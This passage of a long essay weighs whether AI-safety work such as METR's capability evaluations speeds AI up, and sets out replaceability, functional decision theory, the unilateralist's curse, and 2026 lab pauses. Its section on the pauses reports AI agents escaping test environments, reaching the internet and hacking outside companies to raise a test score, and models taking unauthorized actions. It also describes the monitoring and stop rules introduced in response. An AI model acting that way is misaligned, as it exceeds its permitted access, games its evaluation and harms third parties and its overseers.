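Some respondents let Cotra publish their reasons. Kokotajlo was about as confident that the programme was good as he ever is about AI strategy, though he thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. Soares had no idea whether it was good. He feared that tests would give people a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for what to do if the tests showed that dangerous AI had arrived. Habryka leaned positive, but his view depended on what the grants paid for. Spending $5 million to train a frontier model on a wide range of games seemed bad to him, but he thought adjusting existing models for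 less than $1 million was probably fine.

One critic objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in this field, chose the 47 people, and opened her message by saying that she wanted to launch the programme. The answers were also not anonymous, so people who hoped for grants had a reason to answer favourably.

This is a fair objection, and nobody can tell how much difference it made. The missing replies are less of a problem, because even if all 17 people who didn't answer were opposed, 25 of 47 would still have been in favour. A more serious limit is that Cotra asked whether the benefits outweighed the harm, and the published answers don't estimate how many weeks the tests would speed AI up by. The survey is good evidence that informed people in the safety community mostly approved of measuring capabilities in 2023, though it is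 poor evidence about the size of the speed-up.

Open Philanthropy awarded $25 million in grants for tests of AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps. It acknowledged that such tests might accelerate dangerous AI but judged the benefits greater. It refused to fund projects mainly meant to design better agents, which addressed part of Habryka's worry.

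### The case for publishing what AI can do

Christiano had made the fullest argument for such tests that summer, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He had an interest in the matter. The testing group now called METR began as a team at his research centre, and the team asked him to write the essay. He is also married to Cotra, so the team could not apply for her grants. Anticipating the objection, he said he had supported the team because he believed in its work, not the other way round.

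Christiano's main point was that many disasters begin with someone underestimating a model. A company that doesn't know what its model can do won't guard it properly against theft, or may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments are slow to act on dangers they can't see. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

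He expected a much smaller effect on speed. People who build language models already know roughly what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He also didn't think testers would give away many ideas that companies lacked. Within two months of GPT-3's release, for example, several people had independently discovered the trick of asking a model to reason step by step. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

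Part of that guess rests on a version of the overhang argument. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and very little on turning them into agents. If published tests led them to improve agents sooner, they would use up the easy improvements and have fewer left to make later. Christiano guessed that each day of progress gained this way would cost half a day of progress afterwards. He also guessed that a day later on, with powerful AI in the world, was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023:

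cost of one day lost now = 1
value of half a day gained later = 0.5 × 2 = 1

On these figures the speed-up does no net harm. It does a great deal of good if late days are worth more than 20 times as much as early ones, as in Bostrom's scenario, and the half day is regained in that final period. But Christiano was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day being regained, and if none is, the whole day is lost.

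The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Christiano pointed out that slower progress later can't offset an early speed-up in every field at once, since speeding up all of AI by a day brings it a day closer. The offset happens in neglected fields, while a speed-up in a crowded field may grow over time, and agents are no longer neglected. He also liked agents because people could follow their separate steps, but companies such as Mechanize now want to train them on whole jobs by trial and error, which is closer to the methods he was worried about. His case for telling people what models can do still holds, but it has to rest on the value of the information.

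### METR's graph

METR's most famous result is a graph of what it calls time horizons. METR pays experts to do tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the experts take, at which it has a 50% success rate. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

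METR measures this because it is worried about AI taking over AI research. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that METR wants to know how close that is, and that skill in software and machine learning is one of the best signs. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, Wall Street also studies METR's graph closely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores.

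One of the people who wrote tasks for METR now regrets it and explains why in *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026). The essay argues that METR's graph of the length of tasks AI can complete has probably increased existential risk, because AI companies and their investors have more use for it than the public does. Its strongest evidence is Sequoia's *2026*, in which partners at one of the best-known venture capital firms call long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cite METR. Sequoia also extrapolated the trend to agents that do a year of expert work by 2034. The task writer concedes that governments may use the graph well and is unsure whether it is harmful overall.

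Moore's law is the prediction by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. He later called it "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies treated the rate as the pace they had to keep and invested accordingly. METR's trend could also be self-fulfilling. Rein sees it as closer to an economic trend than to a law about machines, since it depends on companies putting ever more money and computing power into training. If investors supply that money because they expect the trend to continue, they help it continue.

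The first of two ways to check whether this has happened is to look for a change in the doubling time after March 2025. Rein says that METR's earliest version of the graph, from December 2024, used only that year's models and already showed a doubling time of four months. In April 2026 the figure was three to four months. The faster pace therefore began before anyone outside METR could have reacted to the graph, and it has changed little since. This is evidence against a large effect, but there are too few data points to rule out a modest one, and progress might have slowed without the extra money.

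A METR researcher, speaking personally, suggested the second check in reply to a reader who called METR's test roughly the last one he would want labs to aim for. The researcher argued that if the graph mainly drove investment in self-improving AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, customers would choose models by time horizon, and leaked plans would include targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter, but that the world doesn't look like this. Someone at a frontier lab added that the labs have their own reasons to care about long tasks, unrelated to METR's test. This seems to conflict with the report of labs competing over their scores, but a company can boast about a score without having trained for it.

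METR's positive case is that the labs already believe AI may soon improve itself, while the public doesn't. Barnes made this case in early 2025 in *The most important graph in AI right now*. People assume that experts would tell them if it were time to panic, she said, and "I am an expert telling you you should freak out". METR also tries to limit the hype. It doesn't publish a ranking of companies, it keeps many of its tasks private, and it has published results that disappointed enthusiasts. In a 2025 trial, programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had in fact become 19% slower. (METR's later estimate was a speed-up of about 20%.)

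The participant who argued that independent thinkers steer the rest of the field thinks Barnes underestimates how much her own group speeds AI up, the same mistake she once saw in Christiano. Neither side has offered a figure, but an example shows how much benefit would offset the effect. Suppose the graph permanently raised investment in AI by 1%, which would have been about $6 billion in 2025. On Christiano's scale, this brings AI forward by roughly three days, which adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk at 0.1 points a month. If better understanding of AI could remove a fifth of a 50% risk, or 10 points, METR would have to be responsible for only a thousandth of that improvement to offset the added risk. If the three days came out of the most productive part of the final pause, METR would have to be responsible for about a fiftieth of the improvement.

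I think METR probably meets the first standard and may well meet the second, since companies and forecasters both rely on its work. But the dates in *AI 2027* did not come from METR's time-horizon graph. Kokotajlo says he and his co-authors had mostly finished writing before METR published the graph.

The information is also useful only if it is accurate, and people read more into the graph than it can support. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range where the best models were improving during 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the plausible range ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. The post's writer suspects that the graph has swayed large investments, but admits to never having been in the boardrooms. One of the graph's main creators wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that many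 people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. Investors who do so may spend billions because of a trend that a few tasks could have distorted.

METR could publish its figures less often or with less publicity, but the researcher who defended the graph didn't find either option appealing for now. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* proposes changing what testers measure. It praises METR's tests of how easily people can monitor a model, because a company can only improve its score on them by building a model that is easier to monitor.

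## Should people count only their own effect, or that of everyone who reasons as they do?

One engineer or donor usually brings AI forward by minutes or hours, while estimates for the whole safety community range from months to years. Someone who counts only her own effect may conclude that she can take a lab job, or buy shares in a lab, with a clear conscience, but thousands of other people may be reasoning the same way.

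### Good for each, bad for all

Counting only one's own effect conflicts with counting everyone's when each person assumes that someone else would step in if she refused a job. Large numbers alone don't create this conflict. If a job does more good than harm when one person takes it, and a thousand people take similar jobs, the good and the harm both grow a thousandfold and the balance stays positive.

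Suppose 1,000 people who worry about AI are considering capabilities jobs at a frontier lab, and each plans to give much of her salary to safety research. Together they would bring AI forward by ten months. If each month lowers the chance that AI goes well by 0.1 percentage points, their work lowers it by one point, or 0.001 points each, while each person's donations raise it by 0.0004 points. If only one of them refuses, the lab hires another applicant who does nine tenths as much work and donates nothing. Her decision then moves the arrival date by about 44 minutes, not her full share of seven hours, so her work lowers the chance by only 0.0001 points, which is less than her donations add. But the lab can't find a thousand such substitutes at once, so if everybody refused, the posts would stay empty and the chance would be 0.6 points higher than if everybody accepted.

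| | One person, if the others accept | All 1,000 together |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 44 minutes | 10 months |
| Harm from the speed-up | 0.0001 points | 1 point |
| Benefit of the donations | 0.0004 points | 0.4 points |
| Net effect of accepting | +0.0003 points | −0.6 points |

Each person is right that accepting improves the outcome, given what the others do, but if they all accept, the outcome is worse than if they had all refused. The result depends heavily on how much work a person's substitute would do. If the substitute would do less than 60% as much as the person, accepting makes the outcome worse even counting only that person's own effect.

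### Would someone else have done it anyway?

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same thing anyway. Advisers at 80,000 Hours used to explain it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Her work saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would have done many of the operations in her place.

80,000 Hours later decided that it had oversold the idea. In its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, one of its founders apologised for a misleadingly simple version that the organisation had sometimes used as a partial defence of harmful jobs. The argument shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and even half the harm of a very harmful job is a lot. Most moral theories outside consequentialism also forbid harming someone who would have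 been harmed anyway, such as shooting a man whom a hitman is about to shoot.

People are most replaceable when many equally good candidates compete for a fixed number of places. A small investor who buys shares in a large listed company is almost fully replaceable, because somebody else would otherwise hold the shares.

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is weaker for jobs at frontier labs, although people often defend those jobs by pointing to the number of applicants. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent, so another good recruit increases the total work they do. The person who gets the offer is also probably better than the next candidate, and so would do more damage if the work is harmful. A substitute would also leave a gap wherever he would otherwise have worked,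 and whether that helps depends on whether it was a rival lab or a safety nonprofit.

Early money can be much harder to replace than later money. Hassabis apparently had no other backer in view when Thiel invested in DeepMind, but Tallinn, Anthropic's first big investor, thinks venture capitalists would have funded the company in 2021 if he hadn't, perhaps on better terms. He thinks the founders preferred investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

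An investor's endorsement may be harder to replace than their money. One reader argued that most of Anthropic's early talent had joined because safety people seemed to endorse the company, in reply to a suggestion that a safety-minded investor's stake was too small to matter. A venture fund could have supplied the money, but not the endorsement of someone who had spent years funding AI risk research. Tallinn thinks it's plausible that such investors helped Anthropic make its first hires, but he isn't sure.

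### Choosing for everyone in the same position

Some people would avoid the trap by asking what would happen if everyone in their position made the same choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops a version of this idea into a general theory of rational choice. The more familiar causal theory tells a person to choose the act that will cause the best outcome. Roughly, functional decision theory tells her to treat her decision as the result of a procedure that other people may also be using, and to choose the result that would be best if everyone who reasons as she does reached it too.

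In the paper's opening example, a woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and reason in exactly the same way. If both cooperate, each receives $1 million. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. By causal reasoning, the woman should defect, because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. Under functional decision theory, she should cooperate, because her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, and each gets $1 million.

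If the thousand job applicants were twins in this sense, each would refuse. But Yudkowsky and Soares count a connection between two people only if both people's choices depend on the same reasoning. Two investors might both buy AI shares because they were born with a taste for risk, but that similarity wouldn't count, because if one talked herself out of buying, the other would still buy.

In a 2025 comment, Tallinn applied functional decision theory to his own investments. People often ask him why he invests in AI if he is worried about it. He thinks they usually exaggerate how much his money speeds AI up, but he accepted that theirs was "a fair criticism" under the theory. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He observed that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who also backed Anthropic early, have similar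 policies. Under the theory, he should judge what all of them do together.

Tallinn said he was open to a better policy, but that it would have to account for three facts. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, he gives more away when he is richer, and the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly. The last two are reasons for someone in his position to own AI shares, even if he counts the effect of everyone who reasons as he does. The first matters less then, unless other investors would have replaced that whole group.

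He mentioned Wei Dai as an example of someone who had chosen differently. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, when the company was valued at $1 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai's work among the forerunners of their theory, but Dai replied that he did not endorse using the theory here and was "very confused" about how to apply such theories in practice. He had refused mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour.

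### How many people really reason alike?

Dai's main objection is that human choices are only loosely linked, because people differ in their risk tolerance, moral views and intuitions about AI. He suspects that if anyone worked out the theory properly, the group whose choices depend on the same reasoning as his would be tiny, perhaps just copies of himself in other possible universes. Following the theory would then lead to nearly the same choices as causal reasoning. Tallinn answered that he used the term loosely to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts, and that he considered Dai and himself members of the same group.

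Another reader thought the theory might undermine itself. If a woman refuses a lab job because of functional decision theory, she no longer reasons like people who have never heard of it, and they will go on accepting jobs.

There may be no correct answer about who reasons alike. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with two calculators that are identical except that one prints a minus sign wherever the other leaves it out. They are doing different calculations if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same calculation if a minus marks a positive number in the second calculator's country. The machines' inner workings don't determine which description is right. Similarly, Tallinn and Moskovitz follow the same rule if the rule is "invest in AI and give the money away", but different rules if it also includes each man's view of each company and how much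 risk he will bear.

The objection is strongest for rival labs. Carlsmith considers the argument that Anthropic should drop out because the AI race is like a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if everyone stops. He rejects it because some competitors seem determined to keep going whatever anyone else does, so their choices don't depend on reasoning like his. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic gave a similar reason for staying. The researcher would probably quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way, but saw no meaningful groups there who reasoned similarly.

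Even a real group of like-minded people has to be large compared with the supply of substitutes for its refusal to do more good than harm. Suppose that the lab in the illustration has 500 people in reserve, each nine tenths as productive as the person he replaces. If 400 of the thousand refuse, the lab fills every post, and safety research loses their donations with almost no benefit in return. Refusing does more good than harm only if more than 750 refuse. Someone who thinks that 50 people reason as she does should therefore accept the job, even if she counts the effects of all 50.

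People can also influence others by example. A famous investor who buys shares in a lab may persuade other people to invest or apply for jobs there, and he should count those effects under any decision theory. This gives Tallinn a firmer reason to consider more than his own money, but an unknown junior engineer has much less influence of this kind to consider.

People who want to act as a group can also make an agreement. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to leave capabilities work for some months, but only if enough of their peers at all the frontier labs pledge the same. They would not have to guess how others reason or give up their jobs for a protest too small to matter. The plan would work only if enough researchers signed and then kept their word once the pledge took effect.

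### When the most optimistic person decides

A group can also do harm when each member wants only the common good and counts her own effect correctly, because some members will misjudge whether that effect is good or bad. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one of several people can do something that affects everyone. Some will overestimate the action's value and others will underestimate it. Since one person is enough, the decision falls to the most optimistic, who is also the most likely to have overestimated. People in this position therefore do risky things too often.

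One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples resembles the reasoning behind some AI labs. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell no one, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out he began to fear a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

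Suppose five alignment researchers independently discover a training method, and publishing it would lower the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points. None of them knows the true effect, so each estimates it, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Each researcher has a 16% chance of wrongly believing that publication would help. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With ten researchers, it is 82%.

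Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share what they know before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can set a higher bar for acting, because her estimate will matter only if it is the highest. They can take a vote, or defer to a law, a custom or one member of the group, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest. The table applies these remedies to the five researchers and to a case where publishing would raise the chance of a good outcome by the same 0.1 points.

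| Rule | Chance of publication if harmful | Chance of publication if helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only if her estimate is above +0.1 points | 11% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Voting and averaging prevent nearly all the harmful publications and very few of the helpful ones. They work here because the five researchers make independent errors. Five researchers who had learned about AI risk from the same essays might all make the same errors.

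A researcher who can't hold a vote among her peers can still choose to publish only if she thinks most of them would approve. Asking a sample of them is better than guessing, and Cotra did this before she funded tests of AI agents. Asking is harder when the information itself is dangerous, because consulting fifty people about a secret method means revealing it to them.

The choice of voters can also bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take an action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A vote among everyone able to found a frontier lab would leave out researchers who avoided capabilities work for fear of speeding AI up, as well as almost everyone the decision would affect.

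The main objection to deferring is that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, but they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful corrective. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their concession. The safety community itself exists because some people ignored the majority of AI researchers. Deferring makes most sense when the action is irreversible and several well-informed people have already considered it and held back.

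The curse also applies to attempts at delay. Any one of thousands of lab employees could leak a model's secrets to cause a scandal, or sabotage a training run, and whoever does so will probably have overestimated the benefit. A pause that works only if every lab joins has the reverse problem, because the lab most pessimistic about the pause can block it. If five labs must all join a pause that would really add 0.1 points, and each is as error-prone as the five researchers, there is a 58% chance that at least one lab honestly concludes that the pause would do harm and stays out. Labs that also stand to lose money by pausing are even more likely to refuse.

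## Can the safety community delay AI on purpose?

The safety community may have changed when transformative AI arrives, mostly as a side effect of its work and mostly by making it arrive sooner. Some members now want to delay it deliberately. Hardly anyone in the community tried to until about 2022, although many thought superintelligence could kill everyone and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it.

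### From planning around the date to trying to move it

In 2022, people who built AI and people who feared it moved in the same circles, and two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. That year a popular blogger illustrated how odd this was by imagining oil companies and environmental campaigners as one "fossil fuel community", whose members all went to the same parties and where Greta Thunberg might tire of protesting and become a coal baron.

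He still thought the case for opposing the labs was weak. Shaming AI companies would most hurt those that responded to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates, and he conceded that a thirty-year gap might be long enough to transform alignment research. By being hostile, the community could also lose access to the labs' models and the goodwill of AI researchers who had not yet taken sides.

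That December, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that the community had dismissed slowing down AI without proper thought. She pointed out that people had held back many valuable technologies, including human cloning and nuclear power, without a world government. She also questioned whether everyone had to race. A country gains nothing by being the first to build an AI that kills its own people, so it has much less reason to race if it believes in the danger.

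Public campaigning took off in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab paused. Some people had signed mainly to hurry regulators or get the public's attention. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Because the ban would end only when both conditions were met, it could last for decades.

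Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026) writes that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. He compares studying alignment on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that researchers have today's models to study, he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

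This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but it leaves out governments. In July 2026 Amodei signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Officials could have started building those tools in 2023, however weak the models were.

### What a lab gains by stopping alone

A lab's lead limits how far it can delay the arrival date by itself. If its followers keep their pace:

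**delay from stopping alone = the shorter of (length of the stop, lead over the next lab)**

Suppose the leader would build transformative AI in 12 months and its nearest follower in 15. If the leader stops for a year, the follower still finishes in 15 months, so the stop delays transformative AI by only three months. A two-week stop would delay it by the full two weeks.

By the same reasoning, labs can delay AI for longer if they cooperate. Suppose a third American lab is 17 months away and the best Chinese lab is 20. If the two front labs stop for a year, the delay is five months, and if all three American labs stop, it is eight. The second lab adds two months by stopping, but only if the leader has stopped too. Each lab therefore has a good reason to wait for the others to stop first.

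The follower's pace could also change. Its staff might relax without a leader to chase, and they would have no new results from the leader to copy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", which implies that a leader who stops would slow the field somewhat. On the other hand, the leader's engineers and investors might move to the follower. These are the results of a year's stop in the same example:

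| What happens after the leader stops | Months until transformative AI | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Follower keeps its pace | 15 | 3 months |
| Follower goes 25% faster, with the leader's staff and money | 12 | none |
| Follower goes 25% slower, with nobody to copy or chase | 20 | 8 months |
| Everyone stops for the year | 24 | 12 months |

A fairly small change in the follower's speed matters more than anything else the leader can control. The table also leaves out any overhang that would let progress jump afterwards.

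A lab can use its lead only once, so the timing of a stop matters too. At 0.1 percentage points a month, three months are worth 0.3 points if the lab stops early. If it builds the system first and spends the three months making it safe before launch, they could be worth about six points at the rates in Bostrom's scenario. This gives a careful leader a good reason to save its lead until the end, but a careless leader can use the same argument every year to put off stopping.

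One campaigner has made the more drastic proposal that any one of the frontier labs should shut down and announce that it doesn't want to be responsible for building the thing that kills everyone. He thinks the political signal would be worth more than the lead. Several labs have said they would slow down if the others did, and a company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be hard to accuse of hype. In the example, if the shutdown had a 10% chance of persuading everyone else to stop for a year, the expected delay would rise from 3 months to 3.9. At a 50% chance, it would rise to 7.5 months.

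The campaigner himself doubts that a shutdown would produce good regulation, though he thinks it would be better than racing. A reader objected that a shutdown would impress people only if OpenAI or Anthropic did it, and that most people would see it as an excuse for losing money if any other company did. A lab that shut down would also lose its influence over how others build AI, although the campaigner suggests it could spend everything it has left on safety research and international coordination.

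### The pauses of 2026

No lab has shut down, but two have stopped some of their work. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to finish, might meet its definition of dangerous hacking capability.

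OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains why the company slowed development. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its defences, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of fears about hacking. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

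The second pause followed on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system again. Work resumed on 1 October. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI said later that month that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.

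Anthropic stopped some work after its models broke into outside systems, but had resumed most of it by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In November it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, this time not in response to a particular incident.

| Pause | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|
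| OpenAI, summer | Hacking of outside companies; Astra's abilities | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, autumn | Agent reached the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic, winter | Time to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks |

These pauses probably moved the arrival date by days. Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's six weeks moved it by two or three days, and at the same ratio OpenAI's 25 days of pauses would have moved it by a day or two. The true figure may be higher because the September pause stopped more kinds of work, or zero if another lab would have built transformative AI first anyway. OpenAI's rivals did not pause with it. In August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

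The new monitoring may delay OpenAI more than either pause. Software now monitors the riskiest training runs and alerts staff if it finds a likely breach of an important security boundary. If staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If a third of its research computing needed monitoring, OpenAI would do about 6% less research on a fixed computing budget. It would lose roughly three weeks a year if progress is proportional to computing power.

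Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scorns pauses on this scale. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait for each new frontier model, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate us from superintelligence. The waits would then total 12 weeks, and the actual delay would be shorter to the extent that research continues during them.

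### Limits on how capable models may become

In November the labs began to discuss a more permanent arrangement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He now suggested that labs adopt common limits on their models and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

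On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed something similar for superintelligence. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and put safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman said the limits could rise as people became more confident in the safeguards and as human abilities grew. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) remarks that Altman runs one of the few companies that could do something about the pace of AI progress.

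A limit needs a measure, and Pachocki's is perplexity. During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of text) and assigns a probability to each possibility. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. Perplexity turns the loss back into a number of choices:

perplexity = e^loss

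A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so labs would set a limit by agreeing not to go below a certain perplexity.

A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought this much better than limiting computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using it more efficiently, so a lab could stay below a cap on computing power and still build a far stronger model. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures, although this showed competitors its progress.

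Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's figures in return and offers to work on shared measures, but he objects to using loss as a limit for three reasons. Much of what makes models capable comes from the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, which loss doesn't capture. Labs could easily game the measure. And a lab that had reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

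The last objection is the most serious for anyone who wants delay. OpenAI's summer pause was in reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise acting on their own, and a limit that pushed labs towards more reinforcement learning could make the danger worse. Kaplan's objections, however, are about which measure to use. By December the two leading labs agreed that some limit was desirable, though neither had committed to a limit that would make it stop.

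Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Did campaigners cause any of this?

In its account of the August pause, OpenAI mentions the break-in and Astra's hacking skills but not campaigners. Fear of being sued could have been enough to make the company stop.

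The safety community's influence is easier to see in the rules OpenAI was following. The second reason for the pause was that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. People worried about catastrophic risk developed the idea behind both. Without such a policy, managers would have had to decide what counted as too dangerous while a nearly finished model was waiting for release.

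The letter of July 2026 is better evidence. Its 1,224 signatories worked at frontier labs, and their main worry was that AI would soon take over AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. The safety community had been warning about this for two decades. Several signatories, including Anca Dragan at Google DeepMind, lead alignment or safety teams. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that support for a slowdown had moved from sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres to co-founders and chief scientists.

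But the signatories had also just watched models do alarming things, and many of them would have been worried without any campaign. Most plausibly, the community supplied an explanation and some procedures, and people used them because of the incidents. If so, earlier warnings had little effect on the date until 2026, when they made a quick response easier, though nobody can say how much slower that response would have been without them.

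The letter's signatories also ask for much less than campaigners want. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, and leave the decision to use them for later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

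Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Soares thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. Soares argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement with the bridge's benefits for commuters. Mowshowitz replied that the letter said about as much as it could without losing signatures. He expected that people with quite different views of the danger could support it, since preparing to slow down makes sense even for someone who doubts that a slowdown will be necessary.

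### Would the public and governments support a slowdown?

Public opinion is no longer the main obstacle to delaying AI in the United States. AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

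A slowdown might cost a great deal of money, however. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on hopes for AI and that a record third of American wealth is in those shares. Voters who tell pollsters they dislike AI's pace may object more to a fall in their pensions. A modest delay needn't frighten investors, though. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay and its 14-day wait, according to a Reuters report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors may have liked the caution or simply noticed how small the delay was.

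The US government's position has shifted. In September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

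His administration has nevertheless interfered with the labs more than any before it. Over the summer, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. These measures show that the government can act quickly when officials are frightened. But they restricted customers' access rather than research, so they probably had little effect on the arrival date. A law that limits what labs do internally, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, would affect it more.

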